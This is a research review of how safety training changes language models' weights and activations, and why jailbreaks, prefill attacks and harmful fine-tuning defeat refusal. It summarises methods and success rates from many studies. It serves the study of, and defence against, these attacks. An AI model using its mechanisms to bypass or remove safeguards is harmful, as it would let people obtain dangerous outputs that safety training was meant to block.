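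An intact harmful component doesn't show that training missed a region. Suppose a toxic cell fires when $k\cdot x$ is above zero, and an ordinary insulting prompt gave 0.4 before training. If training adds an offset that lowers this by 0.5, the result is −0.1 and the cell no longer fires, although its key and value haven't changed. Now take an unusual prompt that gave 0.9 before training. If the same offset applies, the result is 0.4 and the cell still fires, so training reached this prompt but the offset was too small. If the offset is absent, the result stays at 0.9 and training did miss the prompt. The cell's weights are identical in all these cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the activations.

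The toxic cells explain only a small part of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons (memory cells) in each original model to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked by quieting these neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect, but it reproduced only 24% in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

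The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction and the others wrote more, with a modest net reduction in each layer. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was originally positive or negative. Toxic neurons became less active and "anti-toxic" ones more active. Transferring the new activations of all four groups to the original models reproduced 85% to 121% of DPO's effect.

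Those figures make the result look slightly better than it is, because the four groups contain only neurons that moved in the helpful direction and the test leaves out everything that pushed the other way. In every model, the outputs also overlapped less with real Wikipedia text than DPO's did. Still, the contrast with the 256 toxic neurons is large enough to show that the effect is widely distributed. If this holds for refusal too, inspecting the most harmful-looking neurons would miss most of what safety training did.

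### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms they class as reinforcement learning, including DPO. Across ten models, only about 5% to 30% of the parameters changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Most of these models were trained on mathematics or general human preferences, so the findings apply only indirectly to refusal training.

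The changed weights were spread through nearly all the layers, and the rank of the updates was over 99% of the maximum. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. An update can be sparse and still have full rank. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 0.02% of its entries filled, but it gives a nonzero output for every input direction.

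These rank measurements don't show that training has a useful effect along rarely visited directions. If $\Delta W$ is square and has full rank, then $\Delta W\,u$ is nonzero for every nonzero activation $u$, including those orthogonal to the training activations, on which an update has no effect under the span argument. But $\Delta W\,u$ can still be negligible, because rank doesn't measure size. An update that changes the output by 1 along one direction and by a millionth along another has rank two. Rounding can also turn a low-rank update into a full-rank one, because it keeps some entries of the update and drops others.

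Rounding also explains much of the sparsity. Developers commonly run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of parameters receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the BF16 weights stay the same. A change to a weight $w$ must exceed roughly $|w|/256$ to register in this format. For a weight of 0.01 that is about 0.00004, while a typical step at their learning rate is about 0.000003, so the weight would need about 13 steps in the same direction to change. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which the steps accumulate, so fewer weights stay unchanged over a whole run than over a single step. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar result for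 Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, where only 1.27% of the parameters that moved in a step still differed after rounding.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the most direct test in *RL's Razor*. They repeated their reinforcement learning in a 32-bit format, and the models performed identically with no sparsity in the weight updates. The unchanged weights therefore seem to result mostly from the number format and small learning rates.

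Rounding doesn't explain everything. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the changes with a test suited to BF16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. A higher learning rate removed most of this sparsity. But five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. In one middle layer, the overlap between runs was about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The pretrained model therefore partly determines which weights visibly change, regardless of the new data.

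Zhu and colleagues also found that these updates mostly avoid a weight matrix's principal directions, the ones it amplifies most. This isn't evidence that reinforcement learning reaches rarely activated regions, because a matrix may only weakly amplify a direction along which activations constantly vary.

The share of weights that appear to change also depends on how they are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight near 0.001 could move by a full BF16 step and still count as unchanged. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that roughly 98% of parameters changed in variants of Qwen3-14B, whether trained by reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues found 68% unchanged in one version of that model trained by reinforcement learning. Disagreements this large make the percentage of changed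 weights a poor basis for conclusions about whether safety fine-tuning reaches rarely activated regions.

Even from an agreed percentage of changed weights, we could infer little about behaviour. A changed weight $W_{ij}$ alters output $i$ by $\Delta W_{ij}\,x_j$, so it affects every input for which $x_j$ is not zero. If 5% of the weights change in a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, each output depends on about 205 changed weights on average. A typical activation has few entries that are exactly zero, so the layer's output will change at least slightly for nearly every input. But large weight changes can have no effect on a given input, as with the silent MLP cell described earlier.

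Several experiments support this separation between weights and behaviour:

- *NeST* (2026) presents a method that trains only selected neurons, about 0.4 million parameters on average. On text-only models, it cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 44.5% to 1.1%.
- *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two models whose pretraining ended with different text, one with ordinary web pages and the other with safety material. DPO later eroded refusal less in the second model, even though it moved the weights of both by the same relative amount, about 0.0017 per layer. The measurement of weights comes from a single pair of runs.
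- Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier on a new task and measured how much it forgot of an old one. Three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence between the old and new networks' predictions on the new task explained 96%. The same measure explained 71% in their language models.

### Separate or shared weights for safety

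Another approach is to find which weights a finished model needs in order to refuse. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, did this for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, which Meta had safety-tuned extensively. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, and found that about 3% of the weights mattered mainly for refusal. They also split each weight matrix into simple components, or ranks, and found that about 2.5% of those mattered mainly for refusal. Without these parts, the models lost most of their refusals but kept most of their ability on six standard benchmarks.

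This measures how much refusal depends on a weight, not how much safety training changed it. Refusal may rely on weights that training barely changed, and some of the weights that training did change may be unnecessary for it. Wei and colleagues also took their harmful requests from a single benchmark of direct instructions, so they localised refusal only for fairly ordinary harmful requests. Refusing an unusual request might depend on the same weights or on different ones, or the model might have no weights that make it refuse that request.

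Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from five Llama and Qwen models. They tested whether the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most were specific to safety. They trained the aligned models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Compared with keeping an equally large part along random directions, this improved mathematical performance more and made the harmfully trained models more harmful. Any update along the main directions of alignment seems to have a strong effect.

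They also compared the updates with each other. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the main $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions of two updates, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{MSO}=\frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)},$$

which is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller set lies wholly within the larger. A distinct safety subspace should make safety training and harmful training overlap most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. This never happened. In models tuned only for safety, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update. Activations gave a similar picture, with harmful and harmless prompts sharing most of their main directions. The results for weights also held when the safety training used only DPO.

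This is strong evidence against a large part of the model that deals only with safety, but much weaker evidence against a small one. If two sets of 100 directions have 99 in common and the last pair is perpendicular, their overlap is 0.99, but the direction that differs could still determine whether the model refuses. The main directions of activations probably reflect things like topic and grammar, which harmful and harmless prompts share.

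The two studies are therefore compatible, since refusal may depend on a few critical weights within components that the model uses for everything. This sharing could help with rare inputs, because safety training on a familiar request also affects an unusual one that uses the same components. It could also hurt, because any later training that changes those components for another purpose affects both requests too.

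Wei and colleagues found that freezing the critical weights offered little protection against such later training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) weakened models' refusal by fine-tuning them on harmless data. A refusal signal still formed inside these models, but a stronger signal to comply outweighed it near the output. A few safety examples restored refusal, so the trained response seems to have been overridden.

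### Constant shifts on unrelated text

Fine-tuning could reach rare inputs in a much cruder way, by adding the same vector to the activations on every input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such a shift in 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving bad medical advice or believing false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. They then averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations,

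$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{j}(x_n)-h^{\mathrm{base}}_{j}(x_n)\right),$$

separately for each of the first five token positions $j$.

The average difference contained readable information about the training data, even though the text was unrelated to it. When the vectors were translated into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training topic. Adding the vectors to a model's activations made it write text like its training data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning 91% of the time, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models.

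They think the shift is a kind of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. In three models, they replaced the fine-tuned activations along the shift with the original ones. This worsened predictions of the training data in all three and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakened the shift, even at one ordinary sample for every ten training samples. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no detectable trace.

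Safety training in normal development is probably closer to the chat case, because developers mix refusals with many other kinds of example, so it seems unlikely to leave a strong constant shift. The GPT-2 experiment is closer to narrow fine-tuning, since every training pair contrasted toxic with ordinary text, and this may be one reason its offset was so uniform. An average over unrelated text could still miss a shift that appears only on harmful or unusual inputs, so safety training could have wide but selective effects without leaving a readable trace in that average.

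A constant shift wouldn't be very useful for safety anyway, because it changes every input's signal equally and doesn't help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses when some internal signal exceeds 1, and training adds 0.3 to the signal on every input. The model would now refuse an unfamiliar harmful request with a signal of 0.8, but it would also refuse a harmless question with the same signal. It would still answer a harmful request that it fails to recognise, with a signal of 0.2.

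The shifts from safety training appear to depend on the input. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measures how far refusal training moved the activations at the last token of a prompt, comparing full training of all the weights with LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix. LoRA moved the activations less than full training on harmless instructions but more on jailbreaks, which is roughly what a developer would want. DPO moved them less than supervised refusal training and made the model only modestly safer. Distance alone doesn't show whether the activations moved in a direction that promotes refusal, so it can't establish whether training reached a given input.

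Before-and-after comparisons can also confuse the effects of alignment with those of formatting. Chat models usually receive text with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, which the base model may never have seen. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, shows that differences between the two models mix both effects. Controlling for the format in three open models removed a two- to fourfold inflation in the number of directions that alignment seemed to affect. Nakamura then used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change on harmless inputs from the change on harmful ones. The main direction of the raw difference had a cosine similarity of 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that helps to cause refusal. The corrected comparison raised the similarity to between 0.50 and 0.86.

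## How a safety-trained model separates harmful from harmless requests

A safety-trained model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse only the harmful ones. If a harmful request produces activations like those of a harmless one, the model may answer it, even if it correctly refuses other harmful requests.

### An artificial language with unsafe combinations

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how a safety-trained model separates harmful from harmless requests. They used an artificial language so that they could control everything the model saw. Every request in it combines tasks with an object, as the English request "design a bomb" combines the task "design" with the object "bomb". A model may safely design a bicycle or explain the history of bombs, so it has to consider the task and object together.

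In the artificial language, the object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a random grammar. A task is a rule that replaces each symbol with another, and a request specifies two tasks to perform in turn. The grammar works like a branching tree, and Jain and colleagues labelled some branches mostly safe and others mostly unsafe. Eight of the ten main tasks are safe for strings from a mostly safe branch, compared with two for strings from a mostly unsafe branch.

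A small transformer, with six layers and about 3 million parameters, first learned to carry out every request. Safety fine-tuning then taught it to keep carrying out safe requests but answer unsafe ones with "null" symbols, which stand for a refusal. The experiment compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which here means raising the probability of the refusal while directly lowering that of the unsafe answer. With every method, the model scored at least 98% on carrying out safe requests and at least 99% on refusing unsafe ones.

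To find out whether the activations formed separate groups, they measured

$$\tau(x)=\|a(x)-\mu_U\|-\|a(x)-\mu_S\| ,$$

where $a(x)$ is an MLP layer's activation for request $x$, averaged over output tokens, and $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ are the mean activations for unsafe and safe requests. A positive $\tau$ means that the activation is closer to the safe mean. After safety training, safe and unsafe requests formed two clusters, especially in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised fine-tuning did.

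Training also stretched the unsafe cluster along a single direction, which accounted for about 62% of its variance in the last layer after DPO, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. This is probably because all unsafe requests have the same correct answer, while safe requests need many different ones. The model's output also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe requests and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones.

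### How the weight update singles out unsafe requests

Jain and colleagues then examined the weight update $\Delta W$ in the MLP layers nearest the output. The row space of a matrix contains the input directions it responds to, and its column space contains the output directions it can produce. Under plain gradient descent, the row space of $\Delta W$ comes from the training activations, and its column space comes from the error signals.

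Activations from unsafe requests had large components along the main directions of the row space, while those from safe requests had almost none. The training data included safe requests too, but the model already carried them out correctly, so they presumably produced little error and contributed little to $\Delta W$.

The update's column space lay mostly in the null space of $W^\top$, where $W$ is the old weight matrix. This null space contains the output directions that the old weights cannot produce, so the update gives unsafe requests a component they could not have had before. However, the result is partly due to the shape of the old matrix. It turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most 192 dimensions of the 768-dimensional output space. Even a random direction of length 1 would typically have a component of about $\sqrt{576/768}\approx 0.87$ in the null space. Better evidence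 is that further training on ordinary instructions produced updates that lay less in the null space than those from safety training.

Jain and colleagues repeated some of this work on real models. They gave simple English requests to Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and their chat versions, and safe and unsafe requests formed clearer clusters in the chat versions. They checked the column space of $\Delta W$ only on Llama-2, where it again lay largely in the null space. Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with only instruction training, so the researchers compared the chat model with the base model, and the difference includes the effects of both instruction training and safety training. They studied jailbreak activations only in the artificial language.

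### Jailbreaks that resemble safe requests

The artificial jailbreaks follow the two causes that *Jailbroken* proposed. To create competing objectives, Jain and colleagues either paired a safe task with an unsafe one or used an object that mixed material from safe and unsafe branches. For mismatched generalization, they used two task symbols that never appeared in safety training, although each meant the same as a symbol that did. With the larger of two learning rates, the model complied at these rates:

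| Type of request | Supervised | DPO | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unsafe request | 51.6% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Safe task paired with unsafe task | 88.1% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Object mixing safe and unsafe material | 100% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Task symbol absent from safety training | 100% | 96.1% | 98.5% |

Partial compliance probably counts as success in these rates. The supervised model scored 51.6% for carrying out plain unsafe requests and 99.8% for refusing them, so some responses must have counted as both. But the gap between plain requests and the most effective jailbreaks is very large, especially for DPO and unlearning.

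When a jailbreak succeeded, its activations resembled those of safe requests, and $\Delta W$ barely affected them. $\Delta W$ does nothing to activations orthogonal to everything in the safety data, because training missed that region, but it also does almost nothing to safe requests, which the training data covered. Its small effect is therefore not enough to identify the kind of failure. The position of the activations is better evidence, because successful jailbreaks lay near the safe requests, in a region with many training examples but on the wrong side of the boundary. The model had a working refusal mechanism, but the jailbreak didn't trigger it, much as the cashier in the earlier example mistook alcoholic lemonade for a soft drink.

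A change in $\tau$ can be misleading because $\tau$ can shrink toward zero when an activation moves away from both clusters. Suppose the cluster means are 2 apart, so that $\tau$ is 2 at the safe mean and −2 at the unsafe mean. If an activation at the safe mean moves 10 units perpendicular to the line between the means, its $\tau$ falls to about 0.2. An unsafe request that moved far from both clusters in this way would therefore also look less unsafe. But k-means, which groups activations without using their labels, also did poorly at separating jailbreaks from safe requests. That would be surprising if the jailbreaks were far from both clusters.

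Another experiment suggests that the update had some effect on jailbreaks, at least after supervised fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues replaced the weights with $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$, where $\alpha=1$ gives the safety-trained model. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss on safe requests. Scaling up the update could help only if it already pushed jailbreaks towards refusal, but too weakly. Raising $\alpha$ did not help after DPO or unlearning.

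The result for unfamiliar task symbols may not fully apply to large language models. The small model could carry out a task under either of two symbols, but whether it refused depended on which symbol was used. A large model trained on ordinary text may represent synonyms, or even different languages, with many of the same features, which would help refusal generalize from one wording to another.

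### Whether jailbreak activations are really familiar

A model's representations of real jailbreaks don't always resemble its representations of harmless requests. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The set included harmless prompts, harmful prompts and seven types of jailbreak. Earlier studies had used about 100 prompts or fewer of each type, and some had concluded that models represent jailbreaks as harmless. When Gao and colleagues repeated one of these analyses with thousands of prompts, about half the jailbreaks were grouped with harmful prompts instead. In their own analysis, jailbreaks mostly formed separate regions outside the cluster of harmful prompts. In every layer, fewer than 40% of jailbreaks fell inside that cluster.

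They call the edge of the harmful cluster a safety boundary, beyond which the model becomes less sensitive to harmful content. Random pushes away from the cluster also weakened refusal. They then built a defence that pulls unusually large or small activation values back towards their normal range. It blocked over 98% of jailbreaks on average and reduced general performance by less than 2%. This suggests that the unusual values helped the jailbreaks succeed and that the model could still refuse once the defence removed them.

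The maps of these regions are weaker evidence than the defence. They project thousands of dimensions onto a few, which can hide a boundary that exists in the full space. Some of the jailbreaks also add strange text to a request, which could place them in separate regions even if the text has nothing to do with refusal. In the middle layers, the jailbreaks moved closer to harmless prompts but stayed outside the safety boundary, which partly agrees with the findings of Jain and colleagues.

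*Between the Bars* examines jailbreaks whose text was found by a search guided by a model's own gradients. These jailbreaks produced activations far outside the normal distribution, even compared with prompts of very similar meaning. Yet they changed the model in a structured way, and an unsupervised method could separate them from the comparison prompts. The study also used these findings to steer models towards harmful answers without any jailbreak text.

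An activation can be far from the training data and still resemble a harmless request in the features that determine whether the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's component along one direction exceeds 1. Most harmless requests have a component of about 0.2, and most harmful ones about 1.8. A gibberish jailbreak might have a component of 0.3 along this direction and extreme values along hundreds of others. Its total distance from the training data would place it in a rarely visited region, but the model would comply because 0.3 is below the threshold, just as it does with ordinary harmless requests. Poor coverage could still be the cause, because earlier layers might have learned to recognise such inputs with more varied training. To find out, we need to know not only how far the activation is from the training data but also whether the model refuses when its component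 along the refusal direction is raised above 1.

### How many directions carry refusal

Researchers usually look for that signal along a refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) defines it at each layer as

$$r=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal R}h(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal N}h(x),$$

the average activation $h$ over prompts that the model refuses, $\mathcal R$, minus the average over prompts that it answers, $\mathcal N$. To test whether this direction affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations or remove their component along it.

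The method comes from Arditi and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) summarises their finding that, in several open models, removing the direction restored abilities the model was supposed to suppress, while adding it made the model refuse even harmless requests. This is strong evidence that the direction helps to cause refusal, though it doesn't rule out other directions that do the same.

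Later studies found several directions that control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for regions in which every direction controls refusal, and found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested. A cone here is the set of vectors formed by adding non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The typical similarity would be 0.5 if each direction had half its squared length in a shared component and half in an independent one. At that similarity, removing one direction from another would leave about 87% of the other's length, which fits the study's finding that parts of refusal survive the removal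 of a direction. But adding any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. An analysis with sparse autoencoders pointed to a shared core of refusal features, plus others that mainly affect how the model words its refusal.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied which directions training adds to a model's activations. They trained an already safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, and the average harmfulness score of its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to those after it. After supervised training, one direction accounted for nearly all the change in each of the first ten layers. More directions mattered in later layers, and their number peaked around layer 20.

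In later layers, the dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Some smaller directions responded to fictional framing or role play, and one seemed to detect a particular jailbreak method. Deleting certain trigger words from harmful prompts could make the model refuse less, even after training. The model therefore seems to have learned partly to detect how jailbreaks present a request. Claude v1.3 apparently did the same when it refused a harmless role-play. Such cues are unlikely to help when a jailbreak takes an unfamiliar form.

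These counts of refusal directions don't measure how widely safety training reaches. A single direction could be enough for every kind of harmful request if the model has learned to activate it for all of them, while a model with five directions could still miss a rare kind of request that activates none of them.

### Whether the model registers harm while complying

A jailbreak may work because the model fails to represent the request as harmful, or the model may represent it as harmful and comply anyway. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts. They did most of the analysis on four chat models that are fairly easy to jailbreak. For each effective type, they calculated a jailbreak vector, which is the average change in the middle layer's activation when the jailbreak is added to a request. Vectors for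 very different jailbreaks pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66.

Subtracting these vectors while the model ran restored most refusals. Ball and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks that had succeeded, using vectors from the same or other types of jailbreak. On average, fewer than 5% still succeeded in each of the four models, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. So these models could still refuse the requests, and the jailbreaks had prevented them from doing so. Running the same test on the base models would show whether safety training created this ability.

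Ball and colleagues also built a harmfulness vector, the average activation for harmful questions minus the average for similar harmless ones. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly reduced the activations' similarity to this vector at the end of the request. But the jailbreaks that reduced it most were not the most successful, and in Qwen1.5 14B one with a fairly small reduction succeeded 96% of the time. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the subtraction, 30% to 48% of jailbreaks still succeeded in three of the models, far more than before but well below 100%. In the fourth model, MPT 7B, removing it made little difference. Suppressing the harm signal therefore seems to be an important part, but not all, of how many jailbreaks work.

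The harmfulness vector may also measure refusal as well as harm. These models refuse nearly all plainly harmful questions, so the difference between harmful and harmless questions is also a difference between refused and answered ones. Ball and colleagues confirmed that adding the vector makes a model refuse harmless questions. When they averaged over the whole request instead of using only its last token, the reduction was smaller in every model except MPT 7B. Much of the apparent loss of harm recognition could therefore be a loss of refusal.

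Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate harm features from refusal features. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for SAE features that affected refusal across seven categories of harmful request. They classed features that affected refusal in every category as refusal features and those that affected it only in some as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models. Suppressing a much larger random set of features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This suggests that harm features normally help trigger refusal features.

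Yeo and colleagues then compared successful jailbreaks with plainly worded versions of the same requests, which the models refused. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker in the jailbreaks and the harm features were 49% weaker. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker, but the harm features only 10%. When a jailbreak failed, the refusal features were only 18% weaker in Gemma and 10% in Llama. The successful jailbreaks therefore seem to have left Llama's harm features mostly intact but made them activate refusal less strongly. In Gemma, they weakened both the harm features and their effect on refusal.

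A simpler test may support this for Llama, but its result is ambiguous. Yeo and colleagues trained a linear probe on full activations to tell plainly harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe classed about 97% of successful jailbreaks as harmful in Llama and about 48% in Gemma. But a random baseline for Llama also classed nearly everything in the test as harmful, so the probe may have detected the harm or just classed any elaborate prompt as harmful.

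In their feature analysis, Yeo and colleagues considered only features that pointed in directions similar to the refusal direction, so they could have missed harm features that have little to do with refusal. They also used SAEs trained on base models. These SAEs transfer fairly well to chat models, but they could lack features that safety training created. The refusal features they found probably correspond to directions that existed before safety training, though the training may have changed how strongly harmful requests activate them.

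*HARC* (2026) likewise found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which differed most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, an input can activate one without the other. *HARC* hypothesizes that some jailbreaks exploit this separation.

If a model detects harm in a request but doesn't start to refuse, developers need to strengthen the link from harm features to refusal features, because better detection alone would not be enough.

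### Jailbreaks that work on several models

The same jailbreak often works on several models. Angell and colleagues argue that this reflects a flaw in the representations models share, not merely safety training that fails to generalize. They tested 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, which combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

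Researchers measured how similarly two models represent text by giving both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model and counted how many the two models shared. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair with highly similar representations showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

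In three experiments, the researchers then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the imitating model's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, for instance from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the imitating model had not been trained on the other model's answers to harmful requests.

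This is good evidence that representations affect which jailbreaks transfer. It's weaker evidence against the explanation that safety training generalizes poorly, because the two explanations are closely connected. Ren and Sutherland's formula implies that a training example affects the model's response to another prompt more when the model treats the two prompts similarly. If two models represent requests in much the same way and train on similar refusals, refusal should spread to similar prompts in both, and their safety training should fail to generalize to many of the same jailbreaks.

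There may also be a selection effect. Angell and colleagues counted only jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model, and imitation could have changed which ones qualified. If imitation made the model harder to jailbreak, the remaining jailbreaks might be stronger ones that work better on most models. Testing them on unrelated models would help distinguish these explanations. If similarity explains the result, imitation should improve transfer mainly to the imitated model.

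## How far into a response safety training acts

A model writes its response one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The same harmful request can therefore lead to very different internal states, depending on what the model has already written. Safety training covers the state a few words into a refusal much more thoroughly than the state a paragraph into a harmful answer.

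### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the first full account of shallow safety alignment. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from another model, and compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. At each position $k$ in a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, they computed

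$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

which measures how differently the two models would continue the same text. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

Starting the response with a refusal was also almost enough on its own to prevent harmful answers. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when its responses began with "I cannot" and to 2.1% when they began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the longer phrase reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who start to refuse in ordinary text seldom go on to help, so pretraining already teaches a model to continue a refusal. Safety training only has to make the opening words likely. Llama-2's chat version began with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the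 requests.

In the reverse test, the chat model's response began with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to 42.1% after five such tokens and 57.0% after forty, so the protection was much weaker but had not disappeared.

Further fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety protection by changing the first few tokens of its responses. After six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's chat version gave harmful answers to 87.9% of requests, up from 1.5%, and its output probabilities had changed most at those early tokens. Qi and colleagues then repeated the full training with a loss that strongly discouraged changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss.

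These behavioural tests are better evidence than the KL curve, because early concentration isn't specific to safety. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that the divergence between Llama 3 models also fell at later positions in harmless text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics changed predictions most near the beginning of a response, with a small rise again at the end. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response in a preference dataset did better than one trained on the full responses. The beginning of a response often determines what kind of response it will be, so perhaps any fine-tuning would change the beginning most.

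### Newer models and reasoning models

Models from 2025 still had this weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) began responses with harmful text up to thousands of tokens long and checked whether the model refused within the next 50 tokens. After 25 harmful tokens, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open models and found all of them vulnerable to harmful openings, although some reasoning models resisted better. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any tested in these papers.

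Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so it is less clear where their response begins. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. While reading a harmful request, both kinds had partly similar activations along directions linked to refusal. At the first generated token, these activations stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models, which nearly always began with a word such as "Okay", even when they later refused. Replacing that word with a single safety-related one reduced harmful answers from 49% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Longer safety phrases did not work consistently better.

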